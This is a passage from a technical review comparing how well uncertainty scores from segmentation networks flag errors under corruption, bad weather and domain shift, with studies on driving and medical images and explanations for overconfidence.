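Entropy is the simplest score, and more elaborate ones might decline less as images degrade. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) compared entropy with dropout, ensembles and a group of methods that were new at the time. The new methods were designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs in one run of the network, which would suit a car that doesn't have time for ten runs.

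Most single-pass methods use the network's features, the numbers it computes for each location in the image just before assigning a class. After training, the researcher fits a probability distribution to the features of the training images, with one cluster for each class. In use, a pixel gets a high uncertainty score if its features fall where training features were rare. But a network trained only to classify tends to discard information it doesn't need for that task, so an unfamiliar input can end up with the same features as a familiar one. The methods change the training to prevent this problem, known as feature collapse. DDU limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink the distances between inputs. MIR adds a branch that reconstructs the image from the features, which forces the network to retain more information. SNGP limits changes in distance as DDU does, but takes its uncertainty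 from the predicted class probabilities. It replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions become less certain far from the training data.

Postels and colleagues simulated a gradual change from day to night in CARLA, a driving simulator that supplies exact labels. They trained the networks on scenes with the sun directly overhead, at 90 degrees. They then lowered the sun in 5-degree steps to 15 degrees, and in 1-degree steps from there to 5 degrees below the horizon, because the scene changes most sharply near sunset. They also increased the rain in four steps. A separate test used Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors over all strengths together, including the uncorrupted images, averaged over five training runs.

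| Score | Corrupted Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.467 |

MIR and DDU, which score how rare the features are, did much worse than plain entropy, and DDU did worse than chance in CARLA. Pooling the darkness levels should, if anything, have helped them, because darker images probably contain more errors, and a score that simply rose with darkness would have been above 0.5, the level of chance. Postels and colleagues point out that features also carry information unrelated to whether the label is correct. The same methods are good at detecting unusual inputs, which is a different task.

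The other scores are close together. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, but it was 0.001 behind in CARLA. Dropout gave the largest gain on Cityscapes, 0.031, but was slightly worse than entropy in CARLA. Ensembles beat entropy in both tests, by 0.020 and 0.009, but they require training and running several networks. Each figure covers all strengths together, so the table shows how the scores rank but not how steeply each one declines.

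### A steep medical decline and a shallow one

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a U-Net, a common architecture for medical images, to outline blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The dataset has only 40 images, with 16 for training, 4 for setting thresholds and 20 for testing. Mild damage was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a slight blur. Strong damage was noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, a wider blur and a fourfold cut in resolution. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, these noise levels are equivalent to standard deviations of about 5 and 25 in the street images.

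| | Clean | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.764 | 0.517 | 0.186 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.765 | 0.648 | 0.655 |
| Fall in error rate after deferral | 45.6% | 7.9% | 25.0% |

Deferral means handing the most uncertain pixels of each image to a person, and the last row compares the error rate of the remaining pixels with the rate before deferral. In the study's main results, deferral removes a quarter of the pixels. If the same share applies here, that quarter contained 59% of the errors on clean images, 31% after mild damage and 44% after strong damage, whereas a random quarter would contain 25%.

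The slight recovery in AUROC from mild to strong damage is probably meaningless, because the AUROC on undamaged images ranged from 0.71 to 0.83 when Maganti retrained the network on five different splits of the training images. The two levels are also not strictly comparable, since only the strong one reduces the resolution. Maganti does not specify which method produced the uncertainty estimates, but the Dice on clean images suggests it was Monte Carlo dropout. Test-time augmentation ranked errors much better than dropout on clean images, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.722, so its scores might decline differently.

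Maganti says deferral has limited benefit under strong damage because most pixels are wrong, but a low Dice score doesn't imply that. Vessels cover 10 to 15% of a typical retinal image, so a network that missed nearly all of them would have a Dice score close to zero and still label most pixels correctly.

The scores declined much less for brain tumours. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026) trained three networks from different random seeds using nnU-Net, which configures a U-Net automatically for each dataset. They tested the networks on 271 cases not used to train any of them, and degraded the MRI scans with noise, blur, a bias field (a smooth drift in brightness across the scan) and gamma changes (which lighten or darken the mid-tones). Noise and gamma changes barely affected the segmentation. The strongest bias field had the largest effect,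 lowering a single network's Dice from 0.900 to 0.882. The AUROC for errors fell from about 0.87 to 0.86.

Under the strongest bias field, a single network's average uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while its ECE rose from 0.077 to 0.096. Disagreement among the three networks rose by 23% under the same bias field and by 31% under the strongest blur. Shet and colleagues conclude that disagreement is the more sensitive sign that the scans have changed, even though it became slightly worse at locating the errors.

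It is less clear that a hospital could use this sign. The rise in disagreement is an average over 271 cases, and it would have to be large compared with the ordinary differences between patients to identify a single damaged scan. An alarm based on it would also reject many scans that the networks had segmented almost as well as before. Shet and colleagues measured disagreement only in and around the tumour, in a region they defined partly from the true outline, whereas a hospital would have only the predicted outline.

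### Does accuracy or ranking fall faster?

Maganti argues that uncertainty degrades more slowly than segmentation, because strong damage cut the Dice by 75% and the AUROC by only 14%. This comparison understates the decline in the uncertainty score, because a useless score still has an AUROC of 0.5. The fall from 0.765 to 0.655 removed about 40% of the AUROC above 0.5, which is the only part the table below counts. Accuracy means mIoU for the street images and Dice for the medical ones.

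| Test | Accuracy lost | Ranking ability lost |
|---|---|---|
| DRN, noise of 5 | 18% | 14% |
| DRN, noise of 50 | 94% | 72% |
| OneFormer, noise of 50 | 23% | 29% |
| Retinal vessels, mild damage | 32% | 44% |
| Retinal vessels, strong damage | 76% | 42% |
| Brain tumours, worst results | 2% | 3% |

The two columns have different units, so small gaps between them mean little, but the general pattern is fairly clear. While the segmentation is still partly usable, the ranking declines about as much as the accuracy, or somewhat more. The ranking declines much less than the accuracy only where the segmentation has collapsed, and by then the ranking is of limited use. None of these tests found the result a designer would hope for, an intact ranking despite a large loss of accuracy.

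The shape of the decline differs between networks. DRN's AUROC falls by 0.06 to 0.09 at every step. OneFormer's hardly changes until the standard deviation reaches 10, then drops faster and faster. Nearly all of the retinal network's decline comes at the first step, and the tumour networks' scores stay almost level throughout. These could be parts of a single curve that is flat while a network still works well, steep as it starts to fail and flat again just above chance, but this is only a guess, since it rests on four networks and different kinds of damage.

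### What artificial damage leaves out

The labels "mild" and "strong" have no fixed relation to the damage a system will meet in use. The damage Maganti labelled mild cut the Dice by 25 points, whereas the Dice fell by about 6.5 points on real photographs from two other retinal collections. Shet and colleagues chose their maximum damage by eye, using sample scans.

A graded test also partly measures whether the network was trained on that kind of damage. nnU-Net's standard training adds random noise, blur and gamma changes to the images, but no bias fields, which probably helps explain why noise and gamma changes harmed the tumour networks so little. The retinal network was trained with flips, small rotations and changes of brightness and contrast, but without noise or blur, and even the mild level of damage reduced its Dice by a third. Engineers who expect noise can add it to the training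 images, but it is harder to prepare a network in this way for an unseen scanner or city.

Errors may also be harder to detect in real darkness than under added noise. When Some and Namboodiri ran DRN on the night images of Dark Zurich, it mislabelled 66% of the pixels, between its error rates at noise of 25 and 50, but its entropy AUROC was 0.606, lower than at either noise level. This evidence is weak because it comes from one network on 50 night images of different streets, but it gives no reason to expect noise tests to understate how well the scores work in real darkness. Added noise is equally strong everywhere in an image, while a street at night has glaring headlights next to areas that are almost black.

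Finally, adding noise, blur or uneven brightness to a scan doesn't change which tumours are in it. When Shet and colleagues submitted segmentations of the tumour challenge's external cases, a typical failure was missing small satellite tumours away from the main one. Damaging a scan that has only one tumour can't reproduce that failure.

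## Which driving models keep informative scores under bad weather and in new places?

Several groups have compared driving networks in fog, snow, darkness and unfamiliar cities, usually after training them only on Cityscapes. The best-supported choice so far is DINOv2, a vision transformer pre-trained on a very large collection of unlabelled photographs, with a linear layer on top to assign the classes. However, other networks rank their errors about as well, and a later study with a different decoder and a different shift found no general advantage for DINOv2.

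### Accuracy improved, but calibration did not

De Jorge and colleagues took networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on two other sets of real street images. The India Driving Dataset (IDD) comes from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts. ACDC shows streets in fog, rain and snow, and at night. They evaluated only pixels of the 19 Cityscapes classes, so objects the networks have no class for, such as auto-rickshaws, could not add to the errors.

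The older networks in the comparison use ResNet, for years the standard convolutional design. The newer ones are mostly transformers, such as Segmenter and SegFormer, but also include ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design elements taken from transformers. The table shows results for four of these networks, in percent.

| Network | mIoU, Cityscapes | mIoU, IDD | mIoU, ACDC | ECE, Cityscapes | ECE, IDD | ECE, ACDC |
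|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 57.2 | 46.7 | 0.65 | 5.2 | 19.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 | 65.7 | 60.6 | 0.81 | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 0.83 | 4.1 | 18.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 | 62.5 | 59.4 | 1.93 | 6.5 | 21.4 |

Segmenter and ResNet-50 are equally accurate on Cityscapes, which shows German streets in daytime, but Segmenter is more than 16 points more accurate in bad weather. Their calibration errors on ACDC, a dataset of adverse driving conditions, differ by only one point. Whatever made the newer networks more robust did little to improve their calibration.

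In bad weather, the stated confidence of all four networks is off by about 20 percentage points, which is more useful to know here than the relative increase in error. De Jorge and colleagues put the rise in calibration error from Cityscapes to ACDC at about 40-fold for every network, but they divide each network's error by the lowest Cityscapes error of any network, which is very small. ResNet-50's error on ACDC is about 30 times its own error on Cityscapes, and SegFormer-B5's is about 11 times.

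How well the networks ranked their errors followed a different pattern. On Cityscapes, the ResNets had higher prediction rejection ratios (PRR) than most of the newer networks, so their least confident pixels were more reliably the wrong ones. On ACDC, the newer networks had higher PRRs. ResNets with higher mIoU on ACDC also tended to rank their errors worse. The choice of score doesn't explain the reversal, since entropy gave much the same results as the top probability. The order of DRN and OneFormer reversed in a similar way under Gaussian noise. Both reversals are reasons not to choose a failure predictor by its results on clean daytime images.

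The more accurate networks were also worse at detecting images from outside Cityscapes. The small ResNet-18 separated the datasets best by average confidence per image. Weaker separation may not be a defect, because a network that labels a foggy street correctly should not lose much confidence there.

### Equal accuracy, very different scores

The BRAVO challenge of 2024 made comparisons of this kind into a public contest, with nearly 100 submissions. Vu and colleagues, who include the organisers and the entrants, describe six sets of test images. Two are real: ACDC, and a collection of roads with unusual objects on them. The other four are altered Cityscapes validation images:

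- 500 images with artificial raindrops on the lens
- 308 with light flares
- 329 with random backgrounds
- 656 with added objects from 26 unknown classes

In the main track, entrants could train only on Cityscapes. For each image, they submitted a label map and a confidence map. The organisers graded the ordinary pixels by mIoU, ECE and four measures of how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions, including AUROC. They graded the unknown objects separately, by how far confidence dropped on them. They then used harmonic means to combine the measures into a semantic score, an unknown-object score and an overall index. A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component, so an entry could not make up for poor confidence scores with high accuracy.

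The organisers pooled the pixels from all images in a subset, so confidences had to be comparable across those images. A network therefore gets a higher AUROC partly by being less confident on its harder images. The AUROCs below are averages over five subsets and exclude the real images of unusual objects.

| Entry | mIoU | AUROC | ECE | Errors accepted with 95% of correct pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
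| DINOv2, giant, linear decoder | 77.6% | 92.3% | 1.8% | 37.6% |
| DINOv2, small, linear decoder | 66.5% | 91.8% | 2.5% | 44.3% |
| SegFormer-B4, retrained | 67.4% | 89.4% | 4.8% | 48.3% |
| SegFormer-B5 | 67.4% | 77.2% | 30.7% | 71.9% |
| Mask2Former, Swin-B | 67.2% | 47.0% | 55.1% | 82.8% |

The last four entries are almost equally accurate, but their AUROCs range from 92% to below chance. Accuracy on shifted images is evidently a poor predictor of whether the confidence map is useful.

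The two lowest results should be interpreted with care. SegFormer-B5 was one of the organisers' baselines. A team from Bologna and Zurich retrained the smaller SegFormer-B4 with a penalty for physically implausible arrangements of labels, and scored 12 points higher in AUROC at the same mIoU. Either the extra training helped or the two entries computed confidence differently, and in both cases 77% isn't a fixed property of SegFormer.

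The 47% AUROC for Mask2Former, a network that classifies whole regions instead of single pixels, may come from a score for finding unknown objects rather than from the network's ordinary confidence. Vu and colleagues list a baseline called RbA Swin-B. The winning team's report, *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024), gives exactly the same three summary scores for a baseline called Mask2Former-SwinB. RbA stands for "Rejected by All" and is a way of scoring Mask2Former's output to find unknown objects. Judging by its name, it should flag pixels that fit no known class. A pixel that fits two known classes would then look safe, although its label could easily be wrong. Neither report confirms that the baseline used this score, but it would explain an AUROC below 50%. Another entry, PixOOD, did submit a score designed for unknown objects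 as its confidence, and its AUROC was only 73.1%.

Average scores can obscure how well a network performs at night. Across the entries, summary scores in fog, rain and snow correlated with each other at 0.92 to 0.97, but with scores at night at only 0.72 to 0.80. A network that handles fog well will probably also handle snow, but its fog score is weaker evidence of how it will perform at night.

### How a mask decoder arrives at a confidence

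Kerssies and colleagues test mask classification more cleanly by putting two decoders on the same backbone, the giant version of DINOv2. The backbone turns an image into features, and the decoder turns those features into class scores.

| | Linear decoder | Mask2Former decoder |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| AUROC for errors | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| AUPR-Error | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| ECE | 1.8% | 5.0% |
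| Errors accepted with 95% of correct pixels | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| AUROC for unknown objects | 96.9% | 98.8% |

The Mask2Former decoder is slightly more accurate than the linear decoder but clearly worse at detecting its own errors. AUPR-Error usually drops when errors become rarer, but a 0.6-point difference in mIoU can hardly explain a 16-point drop. The gap also appears in real bad weather. On ACDC alone, the combined semantic score was 67.7 with the linear decoder and 49.1 with Mask2Former.

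The linear decoder computes 19 class scores for each small patch of the image, enlarges the resulting map to full size and applies softmax at every pixel. The highest probability is the confidence. With Mask2Former, Kerssies and colleagues obtain it in four steps:

1. The decoder proposes a fixed number of regions. For each region $n$ it gives every pixel $x$ a mask score $m_n(x)$ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly the pixel belongs to the region. A pixel's mask scores need not add up to one.
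2. It classifies each region as a whole, with a probability $q_n(c)$ for each class $c$ and one more for "no object". These do add up to one, but the "no object" part is then discarded.
3. For each class, the pixel's total is the sum over all regions of mask score times class probability:

$$s_c(x) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n(x)\, q_n(c)$$

4. The class with the highest total becomes the label, and that total is the confidence.

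In an invented example of what can go wrong, a model gives one region a 0.98 probability of being road and another a 0.95 probability of being pavement, with the remaining probability for each assigned to "no object".

| | Clear pixel | Contested pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Mask score, road region | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Mask score, pavement region | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Total for road, which is the confidence | 0.91 | 0.93 |
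| Total for pavement | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Road's share of the two totals | 98% | 52% |

The pixel with nearly equal scores for road and pavement gets the higher confidence. This could not happen with an ordinary softmax, where a top probability of 0.93 leaves only 0.07 for all the other classes combined. In a mask decoder, another class's score can rise without lowering the top score.

A second weakness comes from classifying whole regions. If the decoder mistakes a stretch of pavement for road with a probability of 0.98, every pixel well inside that stretch gets a confidence close to 0.98. The mask score falls towards the edge of the region, but it measures whether a pixel belongs to the region, not whether the region has the right class. A network with a linear decoder can also give wrong labels high confidence over a large area, but it scores each patch separately. Training doesn't correct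 this weakness directly, because the mask scores and class probabilities have separate loss functions and neither trains the final total to match the chance of being right.

All of this follows from the formula, but the claim that it causes the lower AUROC is still a conjecture. Nobody in the challenge isolated the cause, and Kerssies and colleagues leave it to future work. They also stress that they used the decoder without modifying it. One test would be to divide each total by the sum of the totals, which needs no retraining and would put the two pixels above in the right order.

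The same formula can explain the good results on unknown objects. If no region includes a sofa on the road, the sofa's totals are low for every class, whereas softmax scores always add up to 100% across the known classes, however badly they fit. In a separate test, De Jorge and colleagues also found mask confidence more reliable in some settings than in others. Mask2Former was best at picking out regions of unknown classes in IDD and ranked its errors better than any other network on Cityscapes, but it did significantly worse on ACDC. Perhaps regions of different classes rarely overlap in familiar images but often do in unfamiliar ones.

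Implementation may matter too, because some programs apply softmax to the totals as if they were raw class scores. With 19 classes, a total of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest then gives the first class a probability of only 0.13. This would explain the high ECE of OneFormer, also a mask classifier, in Some and Namboodiri's experiments. It labelled 96.8% of clean pixels correctly but had an ECE of 0.838, almost exactly 0.968 minus 0.13.

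It would also account for two ensembles in BRAVO, which averaged one or two Mask2Former networks with a network of another kind. If that other network is nearly always sure and 95% of the labels are right, the ECEs should be about 38% and 53%, and the reported values were 38.6% and 52.7%. This is an inference from the numbers, and the entrants do not describe it. If it is right, the high entropy of these networks over correctly labelled areas is an artefact rather than a sign of real uncertainty.

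### What does the DINOv2 backbone add?

DINOv2 won BRAVO's main track, but its pre-training may not explain the good confidence maps. The closest comparison is between two small transformers of the same size, each fine-tuned on Cityscapes with a linear decoder. One started from DINOv2 and the other from DeiT III, which was trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet-1K.

| | DeiT III, small | DINOv2, small |
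|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 44.9% | 66.5% |
| AUROC | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| ECE | 1.7% | 2.5% |

Pre-training with DINOv2 added almost 22 points of mIoU but less than 3 points of AUROC, and calibration got slightly worse. From the small to the giant version of DINOv2, mIoU rose by 11 points and AUROC by half a point. DINOv2 mainly improves the predicted labels. A plain transformer with a linear decoder already ranked errors well, and Kerssies and colleagues were surprised that calibration errors were low without any calibration method.

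The backbone still matters. If two networks have similar AUROCs but one makes far fewer errors, that network leaves fewer errors undetected at any given recall. A high AUROC is also harder to maintain once the errors that are easy to detect are gone.

Pre-training data alone may not determine how well a model performs. When de Jorge and colleagues replaced ImageNet-1K with the much larger ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXt gained 1.8 points of mIoU on ACDC and a ResNet lost 0.8. DINOv2 differs from DeiT III in both its training method and its images, so comparing them on BRAVO can't separate the effects of method and images.

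DINOv2 also won largely because it is good at spotting unknown objects. HMSA, a single network that combines predictions made at several image scales, nearly matched the best DINOv2 entry's semantic score (70.6 against 70.8), but it scored 24.2 on unknown objects, against 84.8 for that entry. An ensemble of HMSA and Mask2Former had the highest AUROC for ordinary errors, 92.6%, but its ECE was 38.6%, so its confidence can't be used as a probability. DINOv2 with a linear decoder is therefore one of several good choices for predicting errors alone, but the only one of them that is also well calibrated and good at spotting unknown objects.

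More varied training images did not reliably lead to higher scores in BRAVO. Its second track allowed training on seven road datasets, real and simulated, and the best semantic score there was 69.3, slightly below the best in the Cityscapes-only track. An ensemble of HMSA networks trained on different datasets scored 66.0, less than the single HMSA network trained on Cityscapes. However, these entries differ in too many ways to show that extra data is useless.

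### Swapping real and simulated streets

Smith and Ferrie, who had submitted the BRAVO ensembles, later tested a larger domain shift in U-SEG. They trained networks on Cityscapes and ran them on VIPER, a dataset of simulated driving scenes, and then did the reverse. They used ResNet-50, the transformer Swin-B and the base version of DINOv2 as backbones, always with a Mask2Former decoder. For each network, they compared a single ordinary prediction with 38 configurations that combined up to 20 predictions per image, using dropout passes, flipped or rescaled copies and earlier video frames.

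Smith and Ferrie judge failure per image and score failure detection by AURC, basing each image's risk on the overlap between its predicted and true labels. Under the shift, absolute performance collapsed in both failure detection and calibration. Failure detection did so even though they chose the settings after seeing the results, picking the best uncertainty measure each configuration could use, from 11 in all, and the better of two ways to reduce an uncertainty map to one number. A team in the field would have to choose without labels and could expect to do worse.

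It is less clear how much of the collapse is due to the scores, because AURC also reflects accuracy, and Smith and Ferrie call their failure detection results very sensitive to segmentation performance. Mismatched class lists add some difficulty, since VIPER has a single "infrastructure" class that includes walls, overpasses and street lights, and Cityscapes bicycles have no counterpart among the VIPER classes that Smith and Ferrie evaluate. The collapse shows that the systems as a whole let many more bad segmentations through, which is what matters to a user, but it doesn't show that the scores' ranking fell to chance.

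No configuration was best throughout. Test-time augmentation was simple and fairly dependable for semantic segmentation, and combining several kinds of prediction sometimes improved calibration. Adding more past video frames made failure detection worse, probably because errors in aligning the frames degraded the segmentation. Changing the dataset or backbone could change the ranking, so Smith and Ferrie suggest starting with the plain network in a setting where mistakes do no harm.

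### Why DINOv2 led in BRAVO but not in U-SEG

DINOv2 showed no general advantage in U-SEG, and it tended to do worse than the other backbones at detecting unknown objects. Smith and Ferrie had trouble training it. Its mIoU on Cityscapes was 75.2%, below ResNet-50's 77.4%, and trying other starting weights, longer training and freezing most of the backbone did not fix this. They attribute the problem to Cityscapes and VIPER being too uniform, since even a small DINOv2 beat ResNet-50 by four points on the more varied ADE20K dataset.

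The training dataset can't be the full explanation. Kerssies and colleagues also trained only on Cityscapes, and their giant DINOv2 with a Mask2Former decoder averaged 78.2% on altered and bad-weather images. They adapted the decoder to this type of backbone and let the pre-trained weights change ten times more slowly than the rest, while Smith and Ferrie followed the original Mask2Former recipe as closely as they could. The training recipe or the size of the backbone may explain more than the dataset.

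The decoder probably matters even more. All the U-SEG networks use Mask2Former, and in BRAVO this decoder lowered the giant DINOv2's semantic score, which covers ordinary pixels, from 70.0 to 49.7. The small DeiT III network with a linear decoder scored 62.8. BRAVO's results therefore give little reason to expect DINOv2 to do best at failure detection in U-SEG. The two studies also measure different things, since one ranks pixels and the other ranks images with a measure that includes accuracy. Testing a DINOv2 network with a linear decoder on VIPER, and scoring it by AUROC, would show whether the two studies still disagree.

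### Foundation models since 2024

The UNCV workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the six test sets and added a track for networks trained only on synthetic images, a setup similar to U-SEG's shift from VIPER to Cityscapes. The announcement includes rules and dates but no results, so the BRAVO ranking above is from 2024.

More recent work has turned to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a foundation model that outlines whatever object a user points to. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, took the backbone of its successor, SAM2, and trained it with a new decoder to label Cityscapes images. The largest version reached an mIoU of 82.4%, level with a good SegFormer. They then compared four sources of uncertainty, using the smallest version:

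- dropout
- test-time augmentation
- ten decoders that share one backbone
- evidential learning, in which the network estimates how much evidence it has for each class

On ordinary Cityscapes images, the ten decoders gave the best calibration and the most informative uncertainty, but they predicted more slowly and had a slightly lower mIoU. Evidential learning came last on every measure. The plain network was well calibrated, but its entropy was the second least informative. Since all four methods share a backbone, the comparison doesn't show how SAM2 ranks against DINOv2.

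Landgraf and colleagues also test on Cityscapes images with heavy artificial rain and fog. They flag the more uncertain half of each image and report the share of errors this catches, which would be 50% with random flagging. They also report the accuracy of the unflagged half, but this depends on the overall error rate, so a drop under fog could come entirely from worse segmentation rather than less informative uncertainty scores.

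Outside driving, *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation* (2025) reports that uncertainty aligns strongly with SAM's errors across several kinds of difficult images. Three of the four methods it compares vary the image, the user's prompt or the network's weights, and the fourth trains an additional network to predict the variance. This is encouraging, but SAM has an easier task than driving models. A user points to the object and SAM only has to outline it, so it can't mistake pavement for road.

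The evidence for semantic segmentation is less encouraging. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* reports that uncertainty is less effective at filtering out errors when the dataset changes. Even on familiar images, how well uncertainty matches the errors depends on the architecture and the class. The dependence on class is a reason for caution about BRAVO's figures. Road, buildings and sky fill most of a street image, so a network could have an AUROC of 92% over all pixels and still rank its errors on pedestrians poorly.

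## Why do uncertainty scores lose their meaning outside the training domain?

A change of domain can damage an uncertainty score in three ways. Misclassified pixels may no longer score as more uncertain than correct ones, the network's confidence may become too high, or the ranking may hold while a threshold chosen on images from the training domain no longer fits. Adjusting the threshold fixes only the last problem. Researchers have proposed several explanations but tested only some of them on segmentation networks.

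### Ranking, confidence and threshold can fail separately

In this invented example, a network labels 100 daytime pixels and 100 pixels in each of three night scenes, and gives each pixel one of two confidence values. The user flags every pixel with confidence below 0.80.

| | Day | Broken ranking | Inflated confidence | Misplaced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More confident pixels | 50 at 0.98, 49 right | 50 at 0.82, 41 right | 32 at 0.98, 29 right | 50 at 0.78, 39 right |
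| Less confident pixels | 50 at 0.70, 35 right | 50 at 0.78, 39 right | 68 at 0.70, 21 right | 50 at 0.26, 13 right |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Errors flagged | 15 of 16 | 11 of 20 | 47 of 50 | 48 of 48 |
| Correct pixels flagged | 35 of 84 | 39 of 80 | 21 of 50 | 52 of 52 |

With the broken ranking, the confidences are still calibrated, because 82% of the pixels at 0.82 are right and 78% of those at 0.78. But flagging the 50 pixels at 0.78 catches only 11 of the 20 errors, and flagging half the pixels at random would catch ten on average. No other threshold would help, because it would flag either every pixel or none.

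When confidence is inflated, the flags still catch 94% of the errors and wrongly flag 42% of the correct pixels, the same rates as on daytime images. The inflation harms only those who use the confidence as a probability, because pixels with a confidence of 0.70 are correct just 31% of the time.

With the misplaced threshold, the user flags the whole image, even though the scores rank pixels as well as they do by day and the confidences match the actual accuracy. A threshold of 0.50 would have caught 37 of the 48 errors and wrongly flagged only 13 of the 52 correct pixels.

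Real shifts often damage uncertainty scores in several ways at once, but not always to the same degree. In the tests by de Jorge and colleagues, bad weather made calibration much worse for every network, while the ranking of predictions by uncertainty was more robust in some networks than in others.

### From uncertain borders to mislabelled regions

On familiar street images, many errors lie along object borders. A pixel on the kerb could be road or pavement, so the network splits the probability between them and the entropy is high. In *ADVENT*, Vu, Jain and colleagues (2018) liken the entropy maps of such images to the output of an edge detector. But entropy is more useful than a real edge detector for finding errors. When Some and Namboodiri tried one, it marked many edges inside objects that the network had labelled correctly and missed errors away from any edge.

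Borders can't account for most of the errors at night. DRN D-22 mislabels about two thirds of the pixels in Dark Zurich, so many of its errors must lie well inside objects and surfaces. If a network mistakes a whole stretch of dark pavement for road, it may give "road" nearly all the probability in the middle of that stretch. Networks also become less certain about pixels they label correctly. Vu, Jain and colleagues found noisy, high entropy on real street images from networks trained only on simulated ones.

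Outside the training domain, the uncertainty scores of wrong and correct pixels overlap. The following shares are derived from the precision, recall and share of flagged pixels that Some and Namboodiri report for entropy, with a separate threshold for each image.

| | Cityscapes (day) | Dark Zurich (night) |
|---|---|---|
| DRN, errors flagged | 97% | 81% |
| DRN, correct pixels flagged | 26% | 69% |
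| OneFormer, errors flagged | 85% | 60% |
| OneFormer, correct pixels flagged | 16% | 36% |

At night, the flags for both networks mark fewer of the errors and more of the correct pixels. OneFormer's entropy has an AUROC of only 0.595 at night, slightly below DRN's 0.606, although OneFormer mislabels far fewer pixels (about 28%).

A weaker form of the problem may already exist in daytime images. On Cityscapes, entropy from the larger DRN D-105 had an AUROC of 0.97 for sky and cars but only 0.65 for walls and 0.69 for fences. A network can easily mistake an entire wall for part of a building, which would be a region error. But walls and fences are also rarer in the images, and Some and Namboodiri emphasise their rarity instead.

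Uncertainty can be concentrated in parts of the image. *ADVENT* studies a large shift, from simulation to reality. *Boundary and Entropy-driven Adversarial Learning for Fundus Image Segmentation* (2019) reports high entropy around soft boundaries in retinal photographs from a new domain, even after partly adapting the network to the new images.

### Why confidence stays too high

Vu, Jain and colleagues describe networks as under-confident on unfamiliar images, while calibration researchers describe them as overconfident. Both descriptions can be true, because Vu, Jain and colleagues compare confidence between domains, while calibration researchers compare confidence with accuracy.

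In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained a network on images from the video game GTA and ran it on Cityscapes. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 60.1%, and its ECE rose from 0.16 to 23.4 percentage points. If the network was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell from about 97% to about 83%, much less than its accuracy did. When a network trained on Cityscapes was run on BDD, a more varied set of real driving images, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 83.9% and ECE rose from 1.5 to 9.6 points.

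One reason is that softmax probabilities always add up to one over the training classes and depend only on the differences between the class scores $z_k$ (the logits). With two classes, logits of 10 for road and 4 for pavement give road a probability of 0.998, and so do logits of 2 and −4. The evidence for both classes can therefore weaken without changing the confidence. Training on daytime images rewards large differences, and the training set contains no night images on which a large difference would be penalised.

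Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a more extreme result. Their theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, a linear output layer and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Within region $l$, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

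$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

The matrix $V^l$ has one row per class. If no region's matrix has two identical rows, then for almost any input $x$ there is a class $k$ whose softmax probability $p_k$ approaches one as the multiplier $\alpha$ grows:

$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as} \quad \alpha \to \infty$$

Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number $\alpha$ makes the network give some class a probability near 100%. As $\alpha$ grows, the input eventually enters one region and stays there, and each logit then grows at a constant rate. Suppose the logit for road grows by 2 for each unit of $\alpha$ and the logit for pavement by 1.9. At $\alpha = 10$ they differ by 1, which gives road a probability of 73%. At $\alpha = 100$ they differ by 10, and the probability is 99.995%. If the logits are divided by a fixed number, as in a common calibration method, the same thing happens at a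 larger $\alpha$.

Hein and colleagues' theorem has little direct bearing on a night street image. They note that it doesn't directly apply to images because pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem also concerns inputs multiplied by ever larger numbers, whereas darkening an image multiplies its pixel values by a number below one. It doesn't cover transformers such as SegFormer and OneFormer either, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear.

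The theorem establishes that a network can be very confident about an input that is nothing like its training data. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks avoid this, because their scores fade with distance from the training examples until all classes have nearly equal probabilities. The experiments in their paper used image classifiers. Overconfidence under shift is well documented for segmentation networks too, but the theorem is at most a plausible part of the explanation.

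### Different images with the same features

When feature collapse gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, no score computed from those features can distinguish them. If a patch of dark pavement at night has the same features as a daytime road, it gets the same logits and therefore the same entropy. A score based on feature density can't separate the patches either, because identical features must have identical density, as *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) notes. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes the same problem for Gaussian processes, which assign high confidence to any input whose features resemble those of the training data.

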